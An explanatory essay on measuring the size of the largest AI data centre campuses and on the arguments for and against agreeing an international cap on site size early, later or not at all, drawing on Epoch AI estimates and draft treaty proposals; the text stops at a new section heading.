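# How large the biggest AI sites will be by 2030, and what it costs to delay a cap on their size

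## How AI sites are measured and what a size cap would limit

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses specialised chips for training and running AI models. The largest reached about one gigawatt of power for computing in 2026. Some people want governments to agree on a facility cap, which is an upper limit on the computing capacity or power of a single AI site. No international facility cap is in force, although advocates have published draft treaties that would create one. A cap needs a unit of measurement, and the units in common use can rank the same sites differently.

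### What a campus contains

A site, or campus, is one or more AI data centre buildings that stand close together and share an owner or operator. The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and draws over 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. Backup diesel generators stand in rows beside the buildings, a substation connects the campus to the grid, and some campuses also burn gas in their own turbines.

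OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight such buildings on 875 acres. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion.

Developers want this many chips in one place mainly because of training, the process of fitting a model to its data. Chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly, which is easier over short links inside a campus than over long ones between cities. Epoch AI notes that each extra site in a training run also needs its own regulatory approval and adds points where the network can fail. However, a developer who spreads training across sites can use spare power in more places. According to *Amazon’s Constellation of Compute*, Tom Brown, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has said that the company may use all of Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to build a single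 system.

A large campus doesn't have to work as a single training machine, though. Its owner can divide it among customers and tasks, including inference (running finished models for users). New Carlisle is part of Amazon's Project Rainier, which spans three states, and Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that most of Rainier's chips were doing inference. A facility cap would limit the capacity at one site, regardless of how the chips there are used.

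### Two measures of power and one of computing

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, without cooling and other overhead. The usual unit is the megawatt (MW), and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). Facility power includes the overhead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the relation as:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

PUE stands for power usage effectiveness, and "peak" PUE compares capacities instead of average consumption. Unless it has better evidence about a particular site, the group assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. Air-cooled sites tend to have a higher ratio than sites with evaporative cooling.

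Both figures measure capacity, the most power a site can draw. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A 1 GW limit on average consumption would therefore be much looser than a 1 GW limit on capacity.

The third unit leaves electricity aside. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the format that most of the largest training runs appear to use. For any other chip:

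H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

This is a theoretical maximum. It doesn't account for memory or the network between chips, both of which affect how much useful work a site does.

Abilene is a good example for converting between these measures because its companies have disclosed more than most. Crusoe, which built the campus, reported 103 MW of IT power per building, or 824 MW for all eight. Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW. That is 1.43 times the IT power and brings the campus to about 1.2 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites Crusoe's disclosure of 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building. Each chip performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a building has the computing power of roughly 125,000 H100s. Epoch AI's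 slightly more precise count is 127,000 H100-equivalents per building, or 1.02 million for the campus.

An "824 MW site", a "1.2 GW site" and a "million-H100 site" can all refer to the Abilene site. Epoch AI estimates that facility power is generally 20–50% higher than IT power, so comparing one company's facility power with another's IT power would show a gap of that size even if their sites had identical sets of chips.

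### The largest operating sites

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI followed with Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 946 MW, and Abilene had about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. By early December, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put that site first.

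By computing, New Carlisle was only third even in the earlier figures. Epoch AI gave it 818,000 H100-equivalents, against 1.11 million at Colossus 2 and 1.02 million at Abilene. The difference comes from the chips, which at New Carlisle are Amazon's own Trainium2. When the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of them were running in Indiana, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counted that as 300,000 H100-equivalents on 398 MW. Each Trainium2 therefore counts as about 0.6 of an H100 and uses 0.8 kilowatts of IT power. A Blackwell chip at Abilene uses about 2.1 kilowatts but counts as 2.5 H100s, so it delivers around 60% more computing per watt than a Trainium2.

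Chinese sites get even less computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that 170 MW supports only 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency to US export controls. At the high end, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100-equivalents on 1,400 MW at Stargate Shackelford, a second OpenAI campus under construction near Abilene.

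| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | IT power needed for one million H100-equivalents (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | 845 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | 1,270 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | 810 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | 2,100 |
| Stargate Shackelford (projected) | 1,400 | 3,623,000 | 2,590 | 390 |

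The last two columns, calculated from the first two by division, show how much a cap's effect depends on its unit. A cap of 1,000 MW of IT power would allow about 790,000 H100-equivalents with New Carlisle's present chips and about 2.6 million with those projected for Shackelford. A power cap therefore lets computing keep growing as chips improve. A cap of one million H100-equivalents would keep the computing limit fixed, but owners with newer chips would reach it with much less power, while Huawei could build a 2,100 MW campus before reaching it. The record for a single site is already growing faster in computing than in power, doubling about every seven months compared with about every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

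### How outsiders estimate capacity

Companies seldom publish a site's capacity in full, so most of these figures come from outside evidence. Researchers find sites through news, company announcements or satellite images. They then date the construction by noting when cleared land, roofs and equipment appear in successive images.

Cooling equipment is usually the best visible clue to capacity, because nearly all the electricity that enters the chips leaves as heat. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is then:

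IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead term covers the heat that power supplies and lighting also give off. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. That almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit document. Air-quality permits also help because they list the capacities of backup generators and gas turbines. Where the number and type of chips are known, the group prefers to multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip, and then by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment. This is more reliable, but few owners release the numbers.

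Colossus 2 can be measured by several of these methods. SpaceX's S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, described clusters totaling about 830 MW of server power by mid-2026, which multiplied by 1.14 gives 946 MW of IT power. The cooling equipment visible at the time could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Company announcements are less reliable. In January 2026, Musk called the site the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power that month at 239 MW.

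Epoch AI reckons that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, that means a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW, which includes the November estimates for both Colossus 2 and Abilene. New Carlisle is harder to assess than its rivals because Amazon cools it with outside air, so satellite images show no chillers or cooling towers. Analysts instead infer when its buildings start up from the state of the roofs and generators. They added the last two buildings, worth 127 MW, in October, based on a rule of thumb about how long fitting-out takes. New Carlisle ranked first in November only because of that assumption, since without the two buildings it would have been at 910 MW, behind Colossus 2.

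Estimates can also go wrong when equipment or a building's purpose is misidentified. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin after mistaking its air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, but rejected the figure as unrealistic for a building that size. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the planned capacity of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, after an industry expert explained that some of the buildings were not for the AI chips in question. The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, so "largest" means largest known, though a gigawatt campus with ordinary cooling would be hard to miss.

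Outside observers could be fairly confident that a site exceeds the cap if it looks twice as large as the limit. They could not settle a dispute about a site that is 10% over without chip counts from the owner, a meter or an inspector.

### Below, at or above the existing sites

Negotiators would also have to decide where one site ends and the next begins. Epoch AI has no hard limit but generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one site. Shackelford is 20 km from the original Abilene campus, so Epoch AI counts the two separately, even though Oracle owns the chips at both and OpenAI uses both. Together they would have 2,224 MW. Memphis has a similar pair, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists SpaceXAI's older 340 MW campus there as a separate site. A cap that defined sites narrowly would give owners a reason to build several compliant campuses close together.

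The level of the cap matters even more. If it were 500 MW of IT power, at least five known campuses would exceed it: Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Abilene, Prometheus (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta (636 MW). Their owners would have to remove or disable chips, or convert part of the space to other uses. One measure of how much they would have to cut is the gap ratio, the capacity of the largest site divided by the cap. Here it is about 2.5, so SpaceXAI would have to give up 60% of Colossus 2.

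A cap at the capacity of the largest site, 1,246 MW in early December, would freeze the maximum size of a site. The gap ratio would be 1 and nobody would have to dismantle anything. SpaceXAI could not extend Colossus 2, but everyone else could still build up to the same level. A stricter freeze would hold each site at the capacity it had on a baseline date, the date a treaty uses as the reference for its limits.

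A cap of 2,000 MW would leave room for growth, with a gap ratio of about 0.6, and would not affect any operating site. Of the five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's November list, only Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would eventually exceed it.

While governments are still discussing a cap, a limit that would have left existing sites room to grow can become one that requires some of them to shrink. At the start of 2026 New Carlisle had 626 MW, so a cap of 1,000 MW would have left it ample room. By December two sites exceeded 1,000 MW, and the same cap would have required both to shrink.

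Whether to agree a cap early, later or not at all depends largely on how much the biggest sites will grow by 2030, and on whether shortages of power, chips or money, or a shift to training across several campuses, will slow that growth. People also disagree about how much each year of delay would add to the gap ratio and to the investment at stake. Some look to past arms treaties for evidence of what happens to weapons stocks during negotiations. The political effect is also disputed, since larger sites might alarm governments into an agreement or might give the sites' owners more reason to fight one.

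## The case for agreeing a cap early

Most advocates of early limits on AI computing worry about what a large training run could produce, and they care about the size of a site mainly because big sites make such runs possible. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues think that AI companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

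The draft sets no maximum size for a site, but its arguments for acting soon are also the main arguments for agreeing a facility cap early. It therefore matters which of them still hold when the limit applies to sites.

### Limits on training and on unmonitored chips

The draft's main limits apply to the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, in a training run. Governments would ban any run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, while developers could start smaller runs without approval. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI estimates that a run at the upper limit would cost around a million dollars.

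Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban at the same level two years earlier, with compulsory safeguards for models above 10²¹ FLOP. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected them to lower as training methods improved. The "compute cap" applies to training rather than to sites, although governments would have to report the amount and location of large concentrations of AI hardware.

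Inspectors can enforce a training limit only if they know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues therefore add a rule about clusters, which are groups of chips that share a location or a fast network. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to sit in a facility that its government has declared to the coalition and that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The authors chose the number partly by working out how long a cluster would take to reach the training limits if it ran at half its peak speed:

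seconds needed = FLOP limit ÷ (H100-equivalents × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5)

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could do a little unapproved training, but breaking the ban would be impractical.

The threshold of 16 does not limit the size of monitored sites, so a declared facility could hold a million chips or more. It could stay where it is, under private ownership, and keep running existing models for customers. If inspectors could not tell whether its chips were doing prohibited training, the owner would have to switch them off. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely, so some sites would grow. The only provision that might restrain overall growth is an optional one under which the United States and China could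 jointly limit yearly production of AI chips to replacements and a modest expansion.

### Why the largest site matters less than the number of chips

The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach the two training limits, and how soon after the agreement took effect governments would have to start monitoring them. The times and deadlines come from Scher and colleagues, except the times for Colossus 2, which were calculated from its December capacity using the formula above.

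| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitoring in place by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 7 seconds | 11 minutes | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Colossus 2 has about 92,000 times the capacity at which monitoring becomes compulsory. If it tripled in size, it would do enough computation to break the training ban in four minutes instead of eleven, but inspectors would treat it the same way and it would be just as easy to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents from their power lines, heat and the space they take up. Most AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so governments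 could be monitoring the majority of the chips within days.

Small clusters are the hardest to find. The paper allows two years to find those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, although its Article V gives governments only 120 days to gather everything above the threshold. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Smuggled chips add to the problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably reached China this way by late 2025.

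The main problem with delay under this draft is therefore that more chips would exist, in more places. A new five-gigawatt campus would add one address to the inspectors' list, whereas the same chips scattered in small clusters would add thousands. Under a facility cap, by contrast, the campus would be the main problem and the small clusters would comply.

### The argument about delay

No single source makes the whole argument for an early cap. Put together from several, it runs like this:

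1. The largest sites and the total stock of AI chips are growing fast.
2. Better training methods let smaller clusters produce equally capable models.
3. Investment in AI creates opponents of any limit.
4. Negotiating a treaty takes years.
5. Each year of delay therefore leaves governments with more to undo.

Scher and colleagues say that more chips will spread if governments wait, and that this will make tracking harder. They also think that large secret state-run facilities probably didn't exist in 2025 but might appear once governments saw what was at stake. They don't discuss how fast the largest site is growing, which is the central fact for a facility cap. The evidence for that growth comes from other sources, such as Epoch AI's finding that the record for computing at a single site doubles about every seven months.

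*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a limit on sites. The paper, co-written by Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI, warns that the window for effective intervention could close within a few years. One of the thresholds it mentions from regulatory proposals is a cluster capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, which would trigger closer scrutiny. In 8-bit operations, that is about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has nearly 30 times as much, so a government that made this figure a ceiling today would be ordering SpaceXAI to give up almost all of the site's computing capacity.

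The point about better methods has the most evidence. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same level of control, governments would have to lower the cluster threshold at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and two after two years. Within three years it would fall below one chip, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computing needed to catch up with existing models might be falling 60-fold a year. At that rate the threshold would drop below one chip in about eight months.

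This is why the draft also includes a ban on research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, which it admits is controversial. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) likewise finds that falling costs increase the number of actors who can train a model to a given level. But it adds that the same efficiency gains raise the performance each actor can get, so the owners of the largest sites would also get more capable models.

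I would be a mistake to treat this as a straightforward argument for an early facility cap.

Better training methods would weaken a cap on facility size no matter when governments agreed it, because a site just under the limit could train a more capable model each year. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research as well.

Delay has already let developers train models that the ban Miotti proposed in 2023 would have prohibited. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for that ban. Many of those models are public and nobody can recall them, so the later draft leaves them in use and limits only further training of them, to 10²³ FLOP. Keeping the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP also made it looser. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a run of that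 size in late 2025 could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing two years earlier.

The first reason Scher and colleagues give for not waiting is that nobody can predict how much computing a dangerous model would take, so governments that wait for a clearer sign may get it too late. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring than checking for new training. In August 2025 the authors thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to need such monitoring. By November they were citing anecdotal evidence that AI was significantly speeding up research inside AI companies. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has grounds to act at once, even if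 the largest site stops growing.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would be costly for industry and financial markets, but they don't argue that opposition will grow with investment. Michael Dickens (2026) makes that argument about pausing AI development in general, in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. Dickens expects the temptation to continue and the lobbying against a pause to become intense once AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people. Enforcement would also get harder, because a person in a garage with a capable model might do research that used to take a team of PhDs. As a counterargument, Dickens suggests that people who lose their jobs to AI may create enough political pressure to outweigh the lobbying. Applying these arguments to the owners of large campuses is an inference, but a natural one when a single site costs tens of billions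 of dollars.

How long negotiations would take is also an inference. Scher and colleagues mention in a footnote that the START nuclear treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent talks, but they don't use this as an argument about timing. MIRI assumed in November 2025 that an agreement would take effect in one to two years, and set the training limit low partly to allow for progress in the meantime. A year later, no such agreement is in force. If the talks took as long as START's and the threefold trend held throughout, the computing needed for a given capability would fall almost 20,000-fold before the treaty began, making any limits written at the start of the talks useless.

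### Weaknesses the authors concede

Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they concede that advances in AI could weaken it. The agreement depends on dangerous models needing large numbers of specialised chips. They saw OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that this might change, since those models improve when they use more computing to work out an answer, as well as when developers use more in training.

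They also concede that the political will is missing, and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could change it. That is a reason to have a text ready, but it doesn't indicate when governments might want one.

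Under the proposal, the two governments would work up to the full agreement in stages. They would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and start tracking chips at home, and would negotiate binding limits only later. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advised against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, would accept domestic limits on the pace of AI development as a start, but recommends moving to international ones if feasible, "the earlier the better".

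A staged approach takes some of the time that the argument against delay treats as scarce. It could still help with a facility cap, because its second stage includes yearly confidential reports on the location and capacity of data centres. Negotiators would need those figures to set a baseline date, and could start collecting them before agreeing on the level of a cap.

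## The case for waiting

Negotiators who begin with declarations and data collection are already postponing the cap, and some people think that is the right order. Hardly anyone has argued for delaying a cap on site size in particular; the published arguments are about when to pause AI development. Applying them to a size cap is an inference, which is stronger for some arguments than for others.

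In September 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI development. According to *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but nobody would defend the six-month pause that thousands of people had requested in an open letter. Most expected AI companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Even Aaron Scher, who later co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, contributed a post titled "It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better" (*AI Pause Debate 2023*, 2023).

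### Saving a pause for the most dangerous period

Some participants preferred what Astral Codex Ten called a "surgical pause". The leading companies would stop just before they built dangerous AI and resume just before their rivals caught up. If China were two years behind, the pause would last slightly less than two years. During the pause, safety researchers could experiment on the most advanced models when their work mattered most.

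The researcher Tom Davidson has made a similar argument in a forum exchange, while calling his views very tentative. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, because he thinks a pause would plausibly do ten times as much good once AI could help with the problems. He describes having "limited chips to spend on pausing" and thinks a pause soon after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing.

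The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Until a highly capable system exists, safety researchers have to work on its weaker predecessors, and they make moderate progress. Once they can test the system itself, Bostrom expects very fast progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for perhaps a year, after which the easy problems run out. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. Bostrom assumes this pattern of progress rather than deriving it from data. The model also includes only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of disease or old age during a long delay. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also gives weight to future generations.

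In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) worked out what has to be true for a later pause to be better than an earlier one. Gan models an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's judgement. The table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause in which companies do safety research instead of improving their models.

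| Productivity of safety research at the end of the period, relative to the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once (percentage points) | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100% | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| 3 times | 100% | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
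| 3 times | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make research more productive and earlier findings go out of date. Even when both are true, it gains only about three percentage points. The model doesn't cover the time before AI automates software engineering, so it can't resolve Davidson's choice between now and two years from now.

Some advocates of an early pause reject the idea that the world will accept only a fixed amount of restraint. Katja Grace argues in *AI pause: the case for ASAP* that one pause would make a second much more likely, because governments would have built the machinery for it and people would have seen that it was possible. Davidson accepts that this could happen, but thinks a first pause that produced nothing useful could make a second less likely.

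A facility cap would probably use up less of any such supply than a pause. With a cap of 2,000 MW, companies could keep training better models at every existing site, and safety researchers could keep studying those models. Because training would continue, the cap would also gain less time than a pause.

A cap is harder to time than a pause. A government can wait until late to order companies to stop training, because nothing has to be demolished. Campuses take a long time to build, so a cap agreed at the last moment would come after the owners had spent the money. But governments that waited too long to limit the size of sites could still restrict what happens inside them. In MIRI's own plan, inspectors would start monitoring the largest sites on the first day. If that worked, an oversized campus would be an expensive nuisance but not necessarily dangerous, which is probably the best reason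 to think a late cap would do little harm.

### Hardware that piles up during a pause

Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years while companies keep making chips and building data centres. When the ban ends, AI companies can start using two years' worth of new hardware at once. AI then improves in a jump instead of gradually, and people have less chance to find problems in the intermediate models. This accumulated hardware is called an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, and the AI Futures Project has warned that computing power left idle under an international agreement could make progress very fast afterwards.

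This argument holds only if the limit eventually ends and companies can then use all their computing. Even then, a jump is avoidable in Gan's model. If a company's computing doubles every six months and it starts a year late, it can follow its original path at the original speed with an eighth of its computing instead of half. A regulator could, in principle, hold it to that speed.

Gan also finds that a jump isn't always harmful. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing, because companies then spend less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels of capability. But this assumes that a given improvement in AI is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about an overhang think a fast improvement is more dangerous, and if the difference is large enough, the pause could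 raise the chance of catastrophe instead.

Supporters of an early cap reply that an overhang builds up when training is limited but hardware is not. Limits on building hardware leave much less of it to pile up. Growing stocks of hardware also make a training pause harder to keep. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country that secretly broke a pause agreement would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later, purely because it would have more computing power. Inspectors would therefore have less time to catch it. With the monitoring costs that Gan assumes, the agreement is worth keeping for both countries only until month 18.9.

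A facility cap is somewhere between a training limit and a hardware limit. It doesn't leave chips idle, since owners can fully use every site up to the permitted size. After the cap ended, they would still have to build any larger site, and even Colossus 2, which grew exceptionally fast, took about 11 months to add its last 1,000 MW. An owner with many smaller campuses could move chips between them sooner than it could buy new ones, but it would still need the buildings and power for a larger site. A sudden jump within months of a decision to lift the cap therefore seems unlikely.

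A facility cap alone wouldn't stop the total number of chips from growing, because companies could build more sites of the permitted size. The time pressure Gan describes would continue unless governments also limited the total. Training methods would keep improving too, and Bostrom counts those improvements as part of the overhang.

Waiting makes a later training pause harder, since companies will own more hardware when it begins. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a plan that includes such a pause, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, they make a deal in 2029 but pause only in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. The plan would ensure that the hardware built in between could be destroyed, to stop either side from exploiting it. According to *AI 2027's author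 returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, each country could hold kill switches for its rival's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. These arrangements cover only computing built after the deal, so each year without a deal adds hardware that they wouldn't cover.

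### Shortages that could do the work of a treaty

A cap would matter less if a lack of electricity, equipment, chips or money stopped the largest sites from growing anyway. This would justify waiting only if the shortage lasted as long as the delay and affected the biggest campus, not just the industry as a whole, because a company can put one favoured site ahead of its others. A power shortage also wouldn't necessarily stop computing capacity from growing, since newer chips do more with each megawatt.

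If shortages did hold, an early cap would also restrict owners very little, because they couldn't build beyond 2,000 MW anyway. Expected shortages are therefore a reason to worry less about delay, but they don't make a later cap better than an early one. Waiting would be better only if it had some other advantage, such as better information about where to set the limit.

### Waiting for evidence of danger

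One argument for waiting is political. Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. People who warn of a catastrophe can also lose credibility if their warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows. David Manheim, who argued for a regulatory pause in the 2023 debate, concluded that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values, and expected further evidence to bring them closer.

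Several recent proposals would have governments prepare now and decide later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise calls for better information about AI capabilities and risks before decisions on precautionary measures. OpenAI has an obvious interest in putting off those decisions because it uses both the Abilene and Shackelford sites.

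The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, comes closest to taking a position on site size. In 2026 it recommended that Congress ensure companies can build data centres in America, and that the government use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. Under this approach the sites would keep growing while officials worked out how to inspect them.

There are some signs that concern is growing along with capabilities. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by IFP's count, called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. That is a notable change from 2023, though they asked for the means to slow AI down and not yet for a limit. A commenter on Grace's post thought the main obstacle to a pause was that few people expected AI to become dangerous soon, and that this obstacle was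 "weakening rapidly". The commenter thought the best time for a pause was more than a year away, but saw an urgent need for plans to verify one.

Waiting works only if the evidence is clear enough to persuade governments and early enough to give them time to act. Like MIRI, Grace doubts that it will be both, and adds that stopping takes time even after the decision to stop.

Researchers also may not need ever-larger sites to get the evidence, since models can keep improving at sites of the same size. Even under a strict pause, governments could make exceptions. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* proposes approving certain training runs so that researchers can learn from bigger systems, provided they can assure the systems' safety.

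One compromise is a conditional cap. Governments would agree now on the limit and the inspections, but the limit would take effect only when tests or incidents showed a specified level of danger. This resembles a version of Bostrom's model in which decision-makers respond to safety tests instead of choosing a date in advance. Tests improve the expected outcome in that version, although Bostrom stresses that their value depends on people's willingness to act on the results. The preparation needn't cost much. According to Kokotajlo's interview, the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

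The drawback is that owners would see the cap coming. According to a passage in the discussion of *Pausing AI ASAP is preferable to agreeing to pause at some…*, companies facing a future pause would borrow heavily and add computing as fast as they could before it began. A commenter doubted that the companies' staff would go along. With a facility cap, the equivalent would be a rush to finish large campuses before the trigger. Governments could remove much of the incentive by choosing a baseline date that had already passed.

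### What the case for waiting predicts

Waiting would do little harm only if growth of the largest site slows soon without a treaty. At the current doubling time of about ten months, the largest site's power would rise from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW to roughly 6,600 MW in two years, and the gap ratio for any fixed cap would be about five times as high. If the doubling time lengthened to three years, the same delay would raise the ratio by only about 60%. Satellite images should show fairly early whether growth is slowing.

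If the political argument is right, governments will move quickly towards binding limits after a serious incident or a clear demonstration of danger. Hearings and voluntary promises while the next round of campuses opens would be evidence against it.

If the case for waiting is right, safety researchers should also get their most useful results from the newest models, and results from earlier models should carry over badly. This will be hard to check because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk. An overhang would be easier to see, because AI capabilities should rise above their earlier trend once a temporary limit on training ended. After a facility cap ended, they should rise more slowly, as companies built larger facilities.

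Governments that say they are using the time to prepare should be able to show progress. If the United States and China haven't exchanged figures on the location and capacity of their data centres by the end of 2027, negotiators will face larger sites with no better means of limiting them.

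## The case against limiting site size at all

Some people would see no harm in larger sites because they think size is the wrong thing to limit. Some of them want to slow AI by controlling how companies develop their models, and others don't want to slow it at all. Few have directly discussed a cap on site size, so applying their arguments to one is partly inference.

### Controlling the models instead of the sites

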